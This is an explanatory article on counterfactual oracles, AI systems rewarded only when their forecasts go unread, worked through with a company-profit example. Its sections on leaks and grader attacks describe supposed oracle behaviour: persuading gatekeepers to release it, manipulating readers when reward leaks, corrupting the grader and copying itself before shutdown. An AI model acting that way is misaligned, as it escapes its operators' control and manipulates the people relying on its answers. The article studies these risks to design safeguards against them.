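# Counterfactual oracles: training an AI to predict what would have happened had its answer not been read

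## Why a prediction can change its own outcome, and which outcome goes unseen

A counterfactual oracle is an AI system that answers questions and earns reward only in randomly chosen cases in which nobody reads its answer. An unread answer cannot influence anyone, so the system learns to predict what would have happened had nobody read its answer. Its operators read its answers in all other cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed an arbitrarily intelligent system, reasoning that a method safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones.

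### Oracles and their influence

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Its operators read each answer, which is a text or a number. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives a political reason for preferring an oracle to an AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build their own values into an autonomous AI they considered safe, but all of them could accept that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

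A confined oracle can still affect the world through its answers. The same paper describes role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts. Five informal games with a ten-dollar stake can't establish how often this would happen, but they show that argument is sometimes enough. An oracle could also supply a technology that has a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. Operators can slow persuasion by allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as answers, but those answers can still push people in a particular direction.

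Armstrong and O'Rourke describe this worry with a small model in which the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least one leads to the oracle's release and the highest reward available, so a system that maximises reward picks that one.

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can still shape events, because people act on forecasts. If a trusted oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors buy, and the price rises. A prediction that comes true because people react to it is called a self-confirming prediction. Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the idea of a public forecast that stays true after publication to two works from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Simon. Machine learning researchers call the general topic performative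 prediction.

More than one forecast of the same event may be self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for their reaction, publishing 10%, 60% or 90% would make that figure correct. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which of the three the newspaper prints, and the bank's survival may depend on it. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats even a purely predictive AI as effectively free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. A reward for accuracy also gives an oracle an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable, as the post *underspecification of oracle ai* points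 out.

Many useful forecasts instead make the predicted outcome less likely. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an oracle that identifies future risks. Its users want a self-negating prophecy, in which they read the warning, take precautions, and prevent the harm. If the oracle's reward depended on what happened afterwards, a warning that worked would count as an error.

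Some current proposals for purely predictive AI still announce the forecast, so they need a way to handle cases where several different forecasts would each come true if announced. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has a component outside the predictor choose among them using explicit, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* has the oracle report a set of values instead of a single one. A counterfactual oracle avoids the choice because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so the forecast cannot confirm itself.

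### Episodes, outcomes and erasure

An oracle is trained in episodes, each consisting of one question, the oracle's answer and any reward that follows. Reward is a number that measures how good the answer was, and training adjusts the oracle so that its answers earn as much reward as possible. Nothing that happens after an episode ends adds to its reward.

The post-episode outcome is the true value of whatever the oracle was asked to predict. It becomes known only after the oracle has answered and, usually, after the episode has ended. For example, an oracle might forecast a company's annual profit in January, but the company publishes its accounts the following winter.

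In each episode, the answer is erased with probability ε, which means that no person ever sees it and a machine scores it. In the other episodes, called read episodes, people see the answer. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only in erased episodes, so these must stay open until the outcome is known.

### A company whose profit depends on the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with 26 fictional companies, whose profits run from 25 down to 0 when nobody reads the oracle's forecasts. Publication changes these profits, because investors and consumers respond to what they read. The company then earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. With *b* for the profit if nobody reads the forecast and *o* for the forecast itself:

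profit if nobody reads the forecast = *b*

profit if people read the forecast = 0.7*b* + 0.6*o*

The company with *b* = 6 would earn 6 if nobody read the oracle's forecast. If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the announcement makes the forecast wrong by 1.8.

Armstrong and O'Rourke stop at 7.8, but simple arithmetic on their rule carries the example further. Suppose that the oracle announces 7.8 next time. The profit is then 4.2 + 4.68 = 8.88. An announcement of 8.88 produces about 9.53. Each correction moves the target again, though by less than before, and the process converges on the forecast that equals the profit it brings about:

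*o* = 0.7*b* + 0.6*o*, so 0.4*o* = 0.7*b*, and *o* = 1.75*b*

For *b* = 6 this gives 10.5. The equation has a single solution, so 10.5 is the only self-confirming forecast for this company.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Profit minus forecast | Profit if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | +1.8 | 6 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | +1.08 | 6 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 14 | 12.6 | −1.4 | 6 |

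An auditor who compares the forecast of 10.5 with the accounts will find it exactly right, even though 4.5 of that profit exists only because people read the forecast.

### Proper scoring rules

Training needs a proper scoring rule, which is a reward whose expected value is highest when the forecaster honestly reports its expectation. That expectation is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A common choice of rule is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is the true value and *o* is the forecast.

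Suppose nobody will read the forecast, and the company's profit will be 5 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4. The best report is then the expected profit, which is 6.

- A report of 6 has an expected squared error of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 9 = 3.
- A report of 5, the likeliest value, has an expected squared error of 1/4 × 16 = 4.
- A report of 7 has an expected squared error of 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 4 = 4.

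In general, the expected squared error equals the variance of the profit (3 here) plus the squared distance between the report and the expected profit, so reporting anything other than 6 increases it. With absolute error, however, the forecaster would do better to report 5 than 6, because the expected error would be 1 instead of 1.5.

The calculation assumes that the forecast does not affect the profit. When people read the forecast, the guarantee fails, and the company example shows how badly. Squared error belongs to a family of proper scoring rules that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. Another member gives a reward of 2*Fo* − *o*², where *F* is the profit and *o* is the forecast. This differs from the negative squared error only by the term *F*². As long as the forecast cannot change *F*, the best forecast under both rules is the expected profit.

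If people do read the forecast, and *b* = 6 for certain, then *F* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*. Under squared error the best forecast is 10.5, where the error is zero. The other rule now gives a reward of 8.4*o* + 0.2*o*², which grows without limit as the forecast grows, so a system that maximised it would announce the largest number it could print. For example, a forecast of 20 leads to a profit of 16.2 and scores 248, while the self-confirming forecast of 10.5 scores only 110.25.

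Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result for forecasts of probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the forecast has no influence on the outcome, every report other than the true expectation scores worse. For any such rule, there are cases in which exactly one forecast is self-confirming but another scores higher. In simulations of a toy setting, they often found errors above 5 to 10%. An oracle rewarded for announced forecasts therefore cannot be relied on to report even the self-confirming value, let alone what the profit would have been if no one had read the forecast.

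### The profit that never occurs

The counterfactual oracle's operators want to know what the profit would be if nobody read the forecast, which is 6. If anyone reads the forecast, that outcome does not occur. The accounts then show a profit of 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and nobody can later find the counterfactual profit in them. In an erased episode the company does earn 6, but nobody gets to use the forecast. So when people can act on a forecast, they never observe the outcome it predicts.

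Someone who knew the reaction rule could work backwards from the accounts by subtracting 60% of the forecast from 7.8 and dividing by 0.7, which gives 6. For a real company, nobody knows the two percentages or whether investors and consumers follow such a simple rule.

### What-if questions and hindsight questions

The question "What would the profit have been if nobody had read the forecast?" is ambiguous. It can be a what-if question about the average profit if the forecast goes unread, or a hindsight question about what the profit would have been in this particular episode, given what did happen in it.

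*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) distinguishes what-if questions from hindsight questions with an example from sport. A player near the goal passes the ball and wonders, "What if I had taken a shot?" This is a what-if question, but it becomes a hindsight question if the player adds what happened next, because the result carries information about the circumstances. In the paper's model, a healthy player who shoots from close range scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit, which happens half the time. The answer to the what-if question is therefore a one-half chance of a goal. If the player does not shoot and the team scores a moment later, however, the goalkeeper must have been unfit, so the earlier shot would certainly have gone in.

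The same distinction applies to the company's profit. Suppose again that if no one read the forecast, the company would earn 5 in a weak year, with probability 3/4, and 9 in a strong year, with probability 1/4. If people read a forecast of 6, the reaction rule gives a profit of 7.1 in a weak year and 9.9 in a strong one. The what-if answer is 6 regardless of the actual profit. An analyst who knows the rule and sees a profit of 9.9 can infer that the year was strong, so the hindsight answer is 9. If the profit is 7.1, the hindsight answer is 5.

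The counterfactual oracle answers the what-if question. It makes its forecast before the year is over, so it has no result to take into account, and its best answer is the expected profit given erasure. That answer is 6 in both weak and strong years. In this example, a user who took it as a judgment about one particular year would be wrong every time, by 1 or by 3, even though the oracle had done what its reward trained it to do.

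The oracle's name obscures this, because many researchers on causation use "counterfactual" more narrowly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with levels for seeing, doing and imagining. It reserves the term "counterfactual" for imagining, which includes questions like "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" The question "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is about doing. Under this classification, so is the oracle's question of what the profit will be if a machine hides the forecast.

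The classification determines which data can settle the question. Schulte and Poupart show that a learner can answer what-if questions from ordinary conditional probabilities if no hidden factor influences both the action and the result. Hindsight questions also require a causal model, even if the learner gathers all its data through its own actions. For the oracle, the action is erasure, and if a properly random draw decides it, erasure and the company's profit have no common cause.

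## The counterfactual oracle: reward only when nobody reads the answer

Operators could remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate people by switching it off after each answer, before anyone reads it. By the time the answer influenced anyone, the episode would be over and no reward could follow. But an oracle that never earns a reward has no incentive to answer accurately either, so its answers would be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke added random erasures to solve this problem.

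### The protocol

An episode runs as follows:

1. The operators ask for the value of some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit in the coming year.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure has probability ε.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome, and takes the value of *F* from a source that the operators chose in advance. It then scores the answer, pays the reward and ends the episode.

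With ε = 0.01, people read 99 of every 100 forecasts on average. After people read a forecast, the operators can start another oracle immediately. Until an erased forecast is scored, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question, because people would read its answer and might change the outcome.

The automated system can score an answer only if the outcome occurs and somebody records it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer this well only if an erasure leads to a real test of the treatment and the scoring system receives the result. The operators must therefore commit to running that test without seeing the forecast. Careless scoring of the hidden answers also makes the answers that people read worse, because the oracle learns only from how the hidden ones are scored.

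### Why the best answer is the expected outcome given erasure

Let *I*ᴇ equal 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S*(*F*, *o*) be the score for answering *o* when the true value is *F*. The oracle's reward is

*R* = *I*ᴇ · *S*(*F*, *o*)

In the formulas below, an E before a bracket means "the expected value of", and an E after the vertical bar means that erasure has happened. The expected reward for an answer *o* is then

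E(*R* | *o*) = ε · E(*S*(*F*, *o*) | E, *o*) + (1 − ε) · 0

The zero in the last term depends on the reward being confined to the episode. Any reaction to a published forecast comes after the shutdown, when the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero. If the oracle's objective also included reward from later episodes, readers' reactions could affect that reward, and the last term would no longer be zero.

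Treating ε as fixed also assumes that the answer cannot affect the draw. This matters because the oracle would usually gain by changing the odds. Suppose a company will certainly earn 6 if nobody reads the forecast, and the scoring rule is 2*Fo* − *o*². An accurate forecast scores 36 in an erased episode and 0 in a read one, so the oracle would gain from more erasures. Under negative squared error, with a profit of either 5 or 9 as in the earlier example, the best forecast scores −3 on average in an erased episode, so the oracle would gain from fewer erasures.

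The remaining term, ε · E(*S*(*F*, *o*) | E, *o*), works as intended only if the grader is secure, meaning that the automated system records the true value of *F* and applies the rule *S* as written. If some answer could corrupt the record or the scoring program, the oracle would maximise the corrupted score instead.

Erasure then breaks the link between the answer and the outcome. Nobody has read *o*, so *F* cannot depend on it:

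E(*F* | E, *o*) = E(*F* | E) for every answer *o*

In the company example, occasional failures to erase a forecast do limited damage. Suppose one in a hundred forecasts meant to be erased reaches the public, and the grader still scores it by squared error. For the company that earns 6 when its forecast goes unread, the best forecast then rises from 6 to about 6.007.

The last step uses the proper scoring rule. Since the answer no longer influences *F*, the expected score is highest when the oracle reports the expected value of *F* under the conditions in which it is scored. The best answer is therefore

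*o* = E(*F* | E)

The probability ε multiplies the whole expected reward, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. An oracle with ε = 0.001 has the same best forecast as one with ε = 0.5, although the first oracle gains much less expected reward by giving that forecast.

When published forecasts were rewarded under the rule 2*Fo* − *o*², a forecast of 20 scored more than the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. Rewarding only erased episodes reverses that ranking. In an erased episode, the company's profit is 6 whatever the forecast, so under the same rule a forecast of 20 scores −160, 10.5 scores 15.75, and 6 scores 36.

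### A family of scoring rules

Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scoring rules from any function *g* that is differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere:

*S*_g(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) · *g*′(*o*)

Here *g*′(*o*) is the slope of *g* at *o*. The score is the height at *F* of the line tangent to the graph of *g* at *o*. Because the line is straight, the expected score is its height at *m*, the expected value of *F*.

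Every such rule is proper because a line that touches an upward-curving graph lies below the graph everywhere except at the point of contact. The expected score therefore never exceeds *g*(*m*), and it equals *g*(*m*) only if the line touches the graph at *m*, which happens when the oracle reports *o* = *m*.

Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the rule 2*Fo* − *o*². With *m* = 6, a forecast of 7 has an expected score of 49 + (6 − 7) × 14 = 35, compared with 36 for a forecast of 6.

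The oracle can also answer several questions in one episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke add up the scores and apply a single erasure to all of them:

*R* = *I*ᴇ · (*S*(*F*₁, *o*₁) + *S*(*F*₂, *o*₂) + … + *S*(*F*ₘ, *o*ₘ))

Each answer affects only one score, and no erased answer can affect any outcome, so the oracle does best by answering each question as if it were the only one. This requires the operators to erase all the answers together. If they hid the forecast for one company but published the forecast for its competitor, investors might move their money between the two, and the published forecast would then affect the profit used to score the hidden one.

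The expected value is not always what the operators want, because it may be a profit that the company can never earn. For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke have the oracle name one possible value *x* and the probability *o* that it will occur. The reward is

*R* = *I*ᴇ · *S*_g(*I*ₓ, *o*)

where *I*ₓ is 1 if the outcome is *x* and 0 otherwise. Whichever value the oracle names, its best choice of *o* is the true probability of that value given erasure. It then expects a score of *g*(*o*), so if *g* increases with *o*, it does best to name the likeliest value.

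Suppose again that the profit will be 5 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the answer "5, with probability 0.75" has an expected score of 0.5625, while "9, with probability 0.25" has an expected score of 0.0625. The function *g* must be increasing as well as strictly convex. For example, *g*(*o*) = (1 − *o*)² is strictly convex but falls as *o* rises from 0 to 1. Under that rule, the oracle would do best to name an impossible profit, such as 7, and correctly give its probability as zero, for an expected score of 1.

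### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle for their 26 fictional companies. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 units and learned only from erased episodes. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking the company in question, and its output was a profit forecast.

During training, the network's mean squared error went to zero when nobody read the forecasts, but not when the public knew them.

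The reaction rule makes it possible to work out where the second error should settle. A fully trained network forecasts the unread profit *b*. If people read that forecast, the company earns 0.7*b* + 0.6*b* = 1.3*b*, so the forecast is too low by 0.3*b* and the squared error is 0.09*b*². The unread profits are the whole numbers from 0 to 25, and the mean of their squares is 5,525/26 = 212.5. If the questions fall equally on all the companies, the mean squared error should therefore settle at

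0.09 × 212.5 = 19.125

This figure is calculated from the rule and is consistent with Armstrong and O'Rourke, who write only that the error does not tend to zero. It is an average, and the errors vary widely between companies. The forecast is off by 1.8 for the company with *b* = 6 and by 7.5 for the company with *b* = 25. More training wouldn't reduce these errors, because the network already gives the forecasts that its reward favours.

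The experiment is weak evidence about safety. The network only had to learn 26 fixed numbers, and it would have learned the same numbers if publication had doubled every profit or wiped it out. It had no information about readers and could not plan, so it could not have manipulated anyone under any reward. The experiment confirms that the design separates what happens when the answer is unread from what happens when it is read, but it does not show that a capable system would not manipulate its readers. No later or larger experiment with a counterfactual oracle appears to have been published.

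The experiment also departs from the formal design, in which the oracle receives a reward of zero in every read episode. The network instead received no feedback from those episodes. Commenters in an online discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, disagree about whether the difference matters. One argues that a long record of answers followed by zero reward could mislead the oracle so badly that it never learns. Another asks why the operators don't skip the learning step in read episodes.

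Zero rewards don't change which answer is best, but skipping them lets a learner find that answer in far fewer episodes, as the company example shows. Under the rule 2*Fo* − *o*² with ε = 0.01, a forecast of 6 earns 36 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.36. A forecast of 7 averages 0.35. A learner that compared average rewards would need about a million episodes per forecast before the difference of 0.01 was twice its standard error. If it ignored the episodes in which the answer was read, it would need only one erased episode per forecast, because it would be comparing 36 with 35.

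### How small a leak makes manipulation worthwhile

The oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers as long as it gets exactly zero reward when its answer is read. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume this condition holds and don't calculate how much unintended reward would restore the incentive, though their reward formula makes that calculation simple.

Suppose that a manipulative answer has a probability δ of earning the oracle a reward *M* in a read episode, despite the shutdown. The same answer is less accurate than the best one, and gives up an amount *A* of expected reward if the draw erases it. The oracle has to choose its answer before the draw, so manipulation pays if

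(1 − ε) · δ · *M* > ε · *A*

or, rearranged, if

δ > ε*A* / ((1 − ε)*M*)

With ε = 0.01, *M* = 1 and *A* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.001/0.99, or about 0.001. A manipulative answer that earned its reward in slightly more than one read episode in a thousand would already be worth more to the oracle than an honest one. The threshold depends heavily on how often the operators erase answers:

| Probability of erasure, ε | Answers that people can read | Leak at which manipulation starts to pay (*M* = 1, *A* = 0.1) |
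|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 read episode in 10 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1 in 90 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1 in 990 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 1 in 9,990 |

Operators who want to read nearly every answer therefore need a nearly perfect barrier between read answers and reward. A larger reward for manipulation makes this harder. If a successful manipulation earned 100 instead of 1, each threshold in the table would be a hundred times lower.

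Even these thresholds are too generous when it comes to small distortions. Under squared error, the penalty for moving a forecast by a small amount *d* is *d*², which shrinks faster than *d*. Suppose that each unit added to the forecast for the company with *b* = 6 raises the chance of a leaked reward of 1 by 0.001. With ε = 0.01, the best forecast is then about 6.05. Any such leak, however small, would move the forecast a little.

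Answers in words are more open to manipulation than answers in numbers. Many phrasings of a forecast may be equally accurate, so the oracle could choose the most manipulative one without losing accuracy. *A* is then zero, and any leak, however small, gives the oracle an incentive to manipulate.

Reward could reach a read answer in several ways. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* points out that the oracle must run at least briefly before it can answer, and suggests that a sufficiently intelligent system could copy itself elsewhere before the shutdown. Ordinary training practice could reward read answers much more often. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings, rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. If operators trained a counterfactual oracle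 on users' ratings of its published forecasts, almost every read answer could earn reward.

The AI could also attack the grader. An answer that corrupts the grader gets its extra reward in erased episodes, which are also the episodes where it gives up accuracy. The probability ε therefore cancels out, so erasing more answers doesn't protect against the attack. The attack increases expected reward once its chance of success exceeds *A*/*M*, which is 1 in 10 with the numbers above. A commenter in the same discussion adds that people can't inspect the erased answers for signs of such an attack, because the design depends on nobody looking at them. Another suggests making the grader so simple that there is little to attack, for instance by having it compute only the distance between the answer and the recorded outcome. That is easy for a profit forecast but much harder for an essay.

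A dangerous answer could also appear by accident. Early in training, the oracle's answers are close to random, and people read most of them. One commenter fears that the oracle might stumble on a message that persuades its readers to release it, while another thinks the chance of this is infinitesimal. The reward rule removes the incentive to write such a message but doesn't stop people from acting on one. Operators could reduce the risk by erasing every answer unread until the forecasts are good. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, addresses the danger by restricting the oracle to a list of permitted answers.

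### Read mode and reward mode as causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram can represent the same design. Its arrows show what influences what, and special symbols mark the system's decisions and the quantity it maximises. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use such diagrams to find which parts of the world a system would gain from controlling. Their diagram of an ordinary question-answering system contains a query, an answer, the state of the world and a reward. An arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

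They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward after information that doesn't help the system decide is removed from the diagram. In the ordinary diagram, such a chain leads from the state of the world to the reward, so the system can gain by using its answer to influence the world.

For the counterfactual oracle, the operators toss a biased coin after submitting the query, and each result removes different arrows:

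- In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. No arrows lead to the reward, so the oracle can influence the world but gains nothing by it.
- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, and a machine compares it with the outcome. No arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world, so the oracle would gain by influencing the world but has no means of doing so.

The oracle thus never has the incentive and the ability at the same time. It must also be unable to tell which way the coin fell. Every answer earns zero reward in read mode, so an oracle that could recognise that mode would have no reason to give people an accurate answer.

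Everitt, Ortega and colleagues simplify the score to 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. This doesn't affect their conclusion about incentives, but it changes the best answer from the expected outcome to the most likely one. For the company that will earn 5 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4, a forecast of 5 has an expected reward of 0.5. A forecast of 6, the expected earnings, is always wrong and gets −1.

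The argument from the diagrams is stronger than a calculation for one particular company, because if no chain of arrows leads to the reward, no choice of probabilities can create an incentive. But the argument holds only if the diagram is complete. If reward leaks into episodes where the answer is read, the designers have left out an arrow, and systems do sometimes find such routes. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention the video game *Super Mario*, in which the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. A system could in principle use this to give itself the maximum score without finishing the game.

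### The twin network

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the counterfactual oracle without a coin, as a twin network that shows the actual world next to a counterfactual one. People in the actual world read the answer and react to it, but the reward depends only on what happens in the counterfactual world, where nobody reads it. No chain of arrows leads from the actual state of the world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make its forecast come true.

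For the company with *b* = 6, the oracle could publish a forecast of 6 and still receive full reward when the profit rises to 7.8, because the counterfactual profit is 6. The twin network needs no erasures, zero-reward episodes or shutdown, but it assumes that something can supply the counterfactual profit in every episode, even though that profit never occurs in the actual world. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues treat the diagram as a description of the objective, and refer to read mode and reward mode as a concrete way to train towards it. In that method, random erasures make the counterfactual world real in a few episodes so that a machine can observe it.

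A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* proposes a more direct way to pursue the twin network's objective. The operators would first collect data by issuing random forecasts and deciding at random whether to read each one. A system with a model of the world would then choose the forecast that scores best against the outcome that would have followed a blank answer. The commenter regards the shutdown and the zero rewards as over-engineering. The operators would still need unread episodes while collecting data, but not afterwards, unless the world changed so much that the old data became misleading.

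Both kinds of diagram describe an agent that already maximises the stated reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call this reward "a kind of fiction", because a finished system often runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. They expect such a system to behave as though it were still maximising the reward from its training. A diagram can't show whether training produces such an agent.

### Erasure only in the planning model

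In Koen Holtman's version, from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasure never happens in the real world. A machine learning system builds a model of the world from a record of past observations. The designer then changes part of that model to create a "planning world". The system works out which action would be best in the planning world and carries out the same action in the real one.

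The oracle's only possible action is to display a text on a screen. People in the planning world always see a blank screen, whichever text the oracle selects. A quality function compares the selected text with what happens in the planning world two time steps later, and the oracle selects the text with the highest expected quality. The real screen then displays that text.

Real users can therefore read every answer. There is no random draw, and no forecast has to stay hidden for a year until it can be scored. Accuracy also counts in full for every question, whereas in the original design it counts only with probability ε. The oracle selects its answer by expected quality in the planning world, where nobody sees the text, so a reward that leaked into the real world would not affect its choice.

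These gains depend on the quality of the learned model. It has to predict how people behave when the screen stays blank, but the real screen always shows a forecast, so the record contains no examples of this. The company with *b* = 6 shows how the model could go wrong. Suppose the record contains forecasts of 6, 7.8 and 10.5, followed by profits of 7.8, 8.88 and 10.5 respectively. The line 4.2 + 0.6*o* fits these points perfectly. If a learning system fitted this line and treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it would predict an unread profit of 4.2. The true figure is 6, because investors who see no forecast behave differently from investors who see a forecast of zero.

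Holtman suggests that the learning system could use episodes in which people asked about something else. A forecast for one company may tell investors nothing about another, in which case the second company's profit is the same as if nobody had read the forecast. This works only if the answers are unrelated. If the two companies compete for the same customers or investors, a forecast for one may change the profit of the other.

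In Holtman's framework, the original design's random erasures are a type of exploration, which means actions a learning system takes partly to find out what happens. The two designs could therefore be combined by occasionally blanking the screen in the real world. This would give the model the observations it lacks, but some answers would again be hidden. In the company example, one blank screen would be enough to reveal that the profit is 6, not 4.2, when nobody reads the answer.

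*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* removes rewards for all deployed answers, even erased ones. Its predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and what happens after an answer goes out never feeds back into training. This makes the random draw, the shutdown and the grader unnecessary. However, preparing the data is demanding, because records of what people have claimed must be kept separate from statements of fact. The paper specifies what this preparation has to achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. The predictor would also lack the steady supply of newly scored forecasts that erasures provide, so its estimate of what the profit would have been had nobody read the forecast could be only as good as the evidence about unread forecasts already in its dataset.

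## Predictors that assume erasure and predictors that average over both cases

A predictor can make counterfactual forecasts without maximising a reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the oracle could be a simple sequence predictor, which forecasts the next observation from a record of past ones, much as a language model forecasts the next word. Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it can, as long as the record shows which forecasts nobody read.

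### An erasure mark in the record

At each turn, the predictor has a history *h* of all past observations and forecasts. Whenever the operators erase a forecast, they add a mark, *e*, to the history before the next observation arrives. The history therefore contains examples of what happens after an *e*.

The predictor gives its best forecast of the next observation assuming the history continues with *e*, whether or not an erasure actually happens. For example, in the record of the company that earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast, a forecast of 6 usually comes before a profit of 7.8. But the profit after an *e* is always 6, so the predictor always answers 6.

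This works only if an erased forecast has no effect on what happens next. With *y* for the next observation, and *o* and *o*′ for any two forecasts, Armstrong requires that

P(*y* | *h*, *e*, *o*) = P(*y* | *h*, *e*, *o*′)

The reward-based design needs the same independence. Unlike that design, the sequence predictor can safely have information about whether people will read its answer, because it assumes erasure either way. Training still requires a measure of how well the predictor fits the record, and Armstrong does not specify one. Under squared error, the best forecast is again the expected outcome given erasure.

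A predictor with a causal model of the world can forecast what would follow an erasure even if the record contains no explicit marks. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* takes a similar step by blanking the screen only in the planning world.

Armstrong also extends the idea to systems that act. Suppose the designers want a system to pursue some goal without influencing whether people press its off-switch. They pick a default action and let *z* stand for whatever the system must not influence. The system then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

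Σ P(*z* | default action, *h*) · E(*S*(*y*, *a*) | *z*, *a*, *h*)

where the sum runs over all values of *z*, and *S* is the score. The system thus evaluates each action as if *z* had turned out the way it would have under the default. For the company, *z* is what people read and the default is a blank page, so the formula selects the forecast that scores best when people have read nothing, which is 6.

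The formula requires that any value of *z* that can occur under the default can also occur under every other action. Erasure meets this requirement for an oracle, because the oracle can then produce a forecast that nobody reads. Everitt and colleagues expect their twin-network version of the counterfactual oracle to help with incentive problems in many other settings.

### What the forecast becomes without the mark

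Armstrong writes that if the predictor no longer assumes erasure, it becomes an ordinary self-confirming predictor. It then forecasts 10.5 for the company. This is right if people are certain to read the forecast, or if the predictor can infer from a missing mark that they will.

Suppose instead that the operators still erase forecasts with probability ε but don't record which ones. The predictor then has to cover both possibilities with one number. With *F* for the profit, a correct forecast *o* satisfies

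*o* = ε · E(*F* | erased) + (1 − ε) · E(*F* | read, *o*)

A predictor that reports such an average is a mixture predictor. It averages over two situations, unlike a Bayes mixture, which averages over many hypotheses about the world. No paper or post appears to define this ε-mixture formally, so the formulas for the company are worked out from its reaction rule.

The forecast *o* appears on both sides of the equation because the profit in read episodes depends on it. For the company, the average profit after a forecast of *o* is

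ε*b* + (1 − ε)(0.7*b* + 0.6*o*) = *b*(0.7 + 0.3ε) + 0.6(1 − ε)*o*

With *b* = 6 and ε = 0.1, this equals 4.38 + 0.54*o*.

Ordinary retraining solves the equation without anyone intending it to. Suppose the predictor starts with a forecast of 6. The average profit is then 7.62, so the operators retrain the predictor to say 7.62. The average profit rises to 8.49, and after the next rounds of retraining to 8.97 and 9.22. Each round removes 46% of the remaining distance, and the forecast settles at

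*o* = *b*(0.7 + 0.3ε) / (0.4 + 0.6ε)

which is 9.52 for this company.

The post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that two general methods of repeated retraining end at fixed points of this kind. It also discusses Armstrong's "backwards-facing oracle", which fits past data and ignores the effect of its next answer. Researchers on performative prediction call forecasts at these fixed points performatively stable, because retraining on their consequences leaves them unchanged. The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* learns from a fixed dataset, so it is never retrained in this way.

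Retraining converges here because readers react only moderately. If each unit added to a published forecast raised the profit by 1.2 instead of 0.6, the multiplier at ε = 0.1 would be 1.08, and each round of retraining would move the forecast further from the fixed point.

### Cases with no correct forecast

The question about the company has exactly one correct mixture forecast, but other questions have none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which every published Covid-19 forecast is wrong. If the forecast puts the probability of many infections above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and few people are infected. Otherwise, the government does nothing and many people are infected.

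Occasional erasures don't solve this. Suppose that the government does nothing when it sees no forecast, and that the erasure probability ε is 0.1. A forecast of 50% or less always leads to many infections, while a higher forecast leads to many infections only in the 10% of episodes in which nobody reads it, so no mixture forecast is correct. The correct answer to the counterfactual question is 100%, because many infections are certain when no forecast is published.

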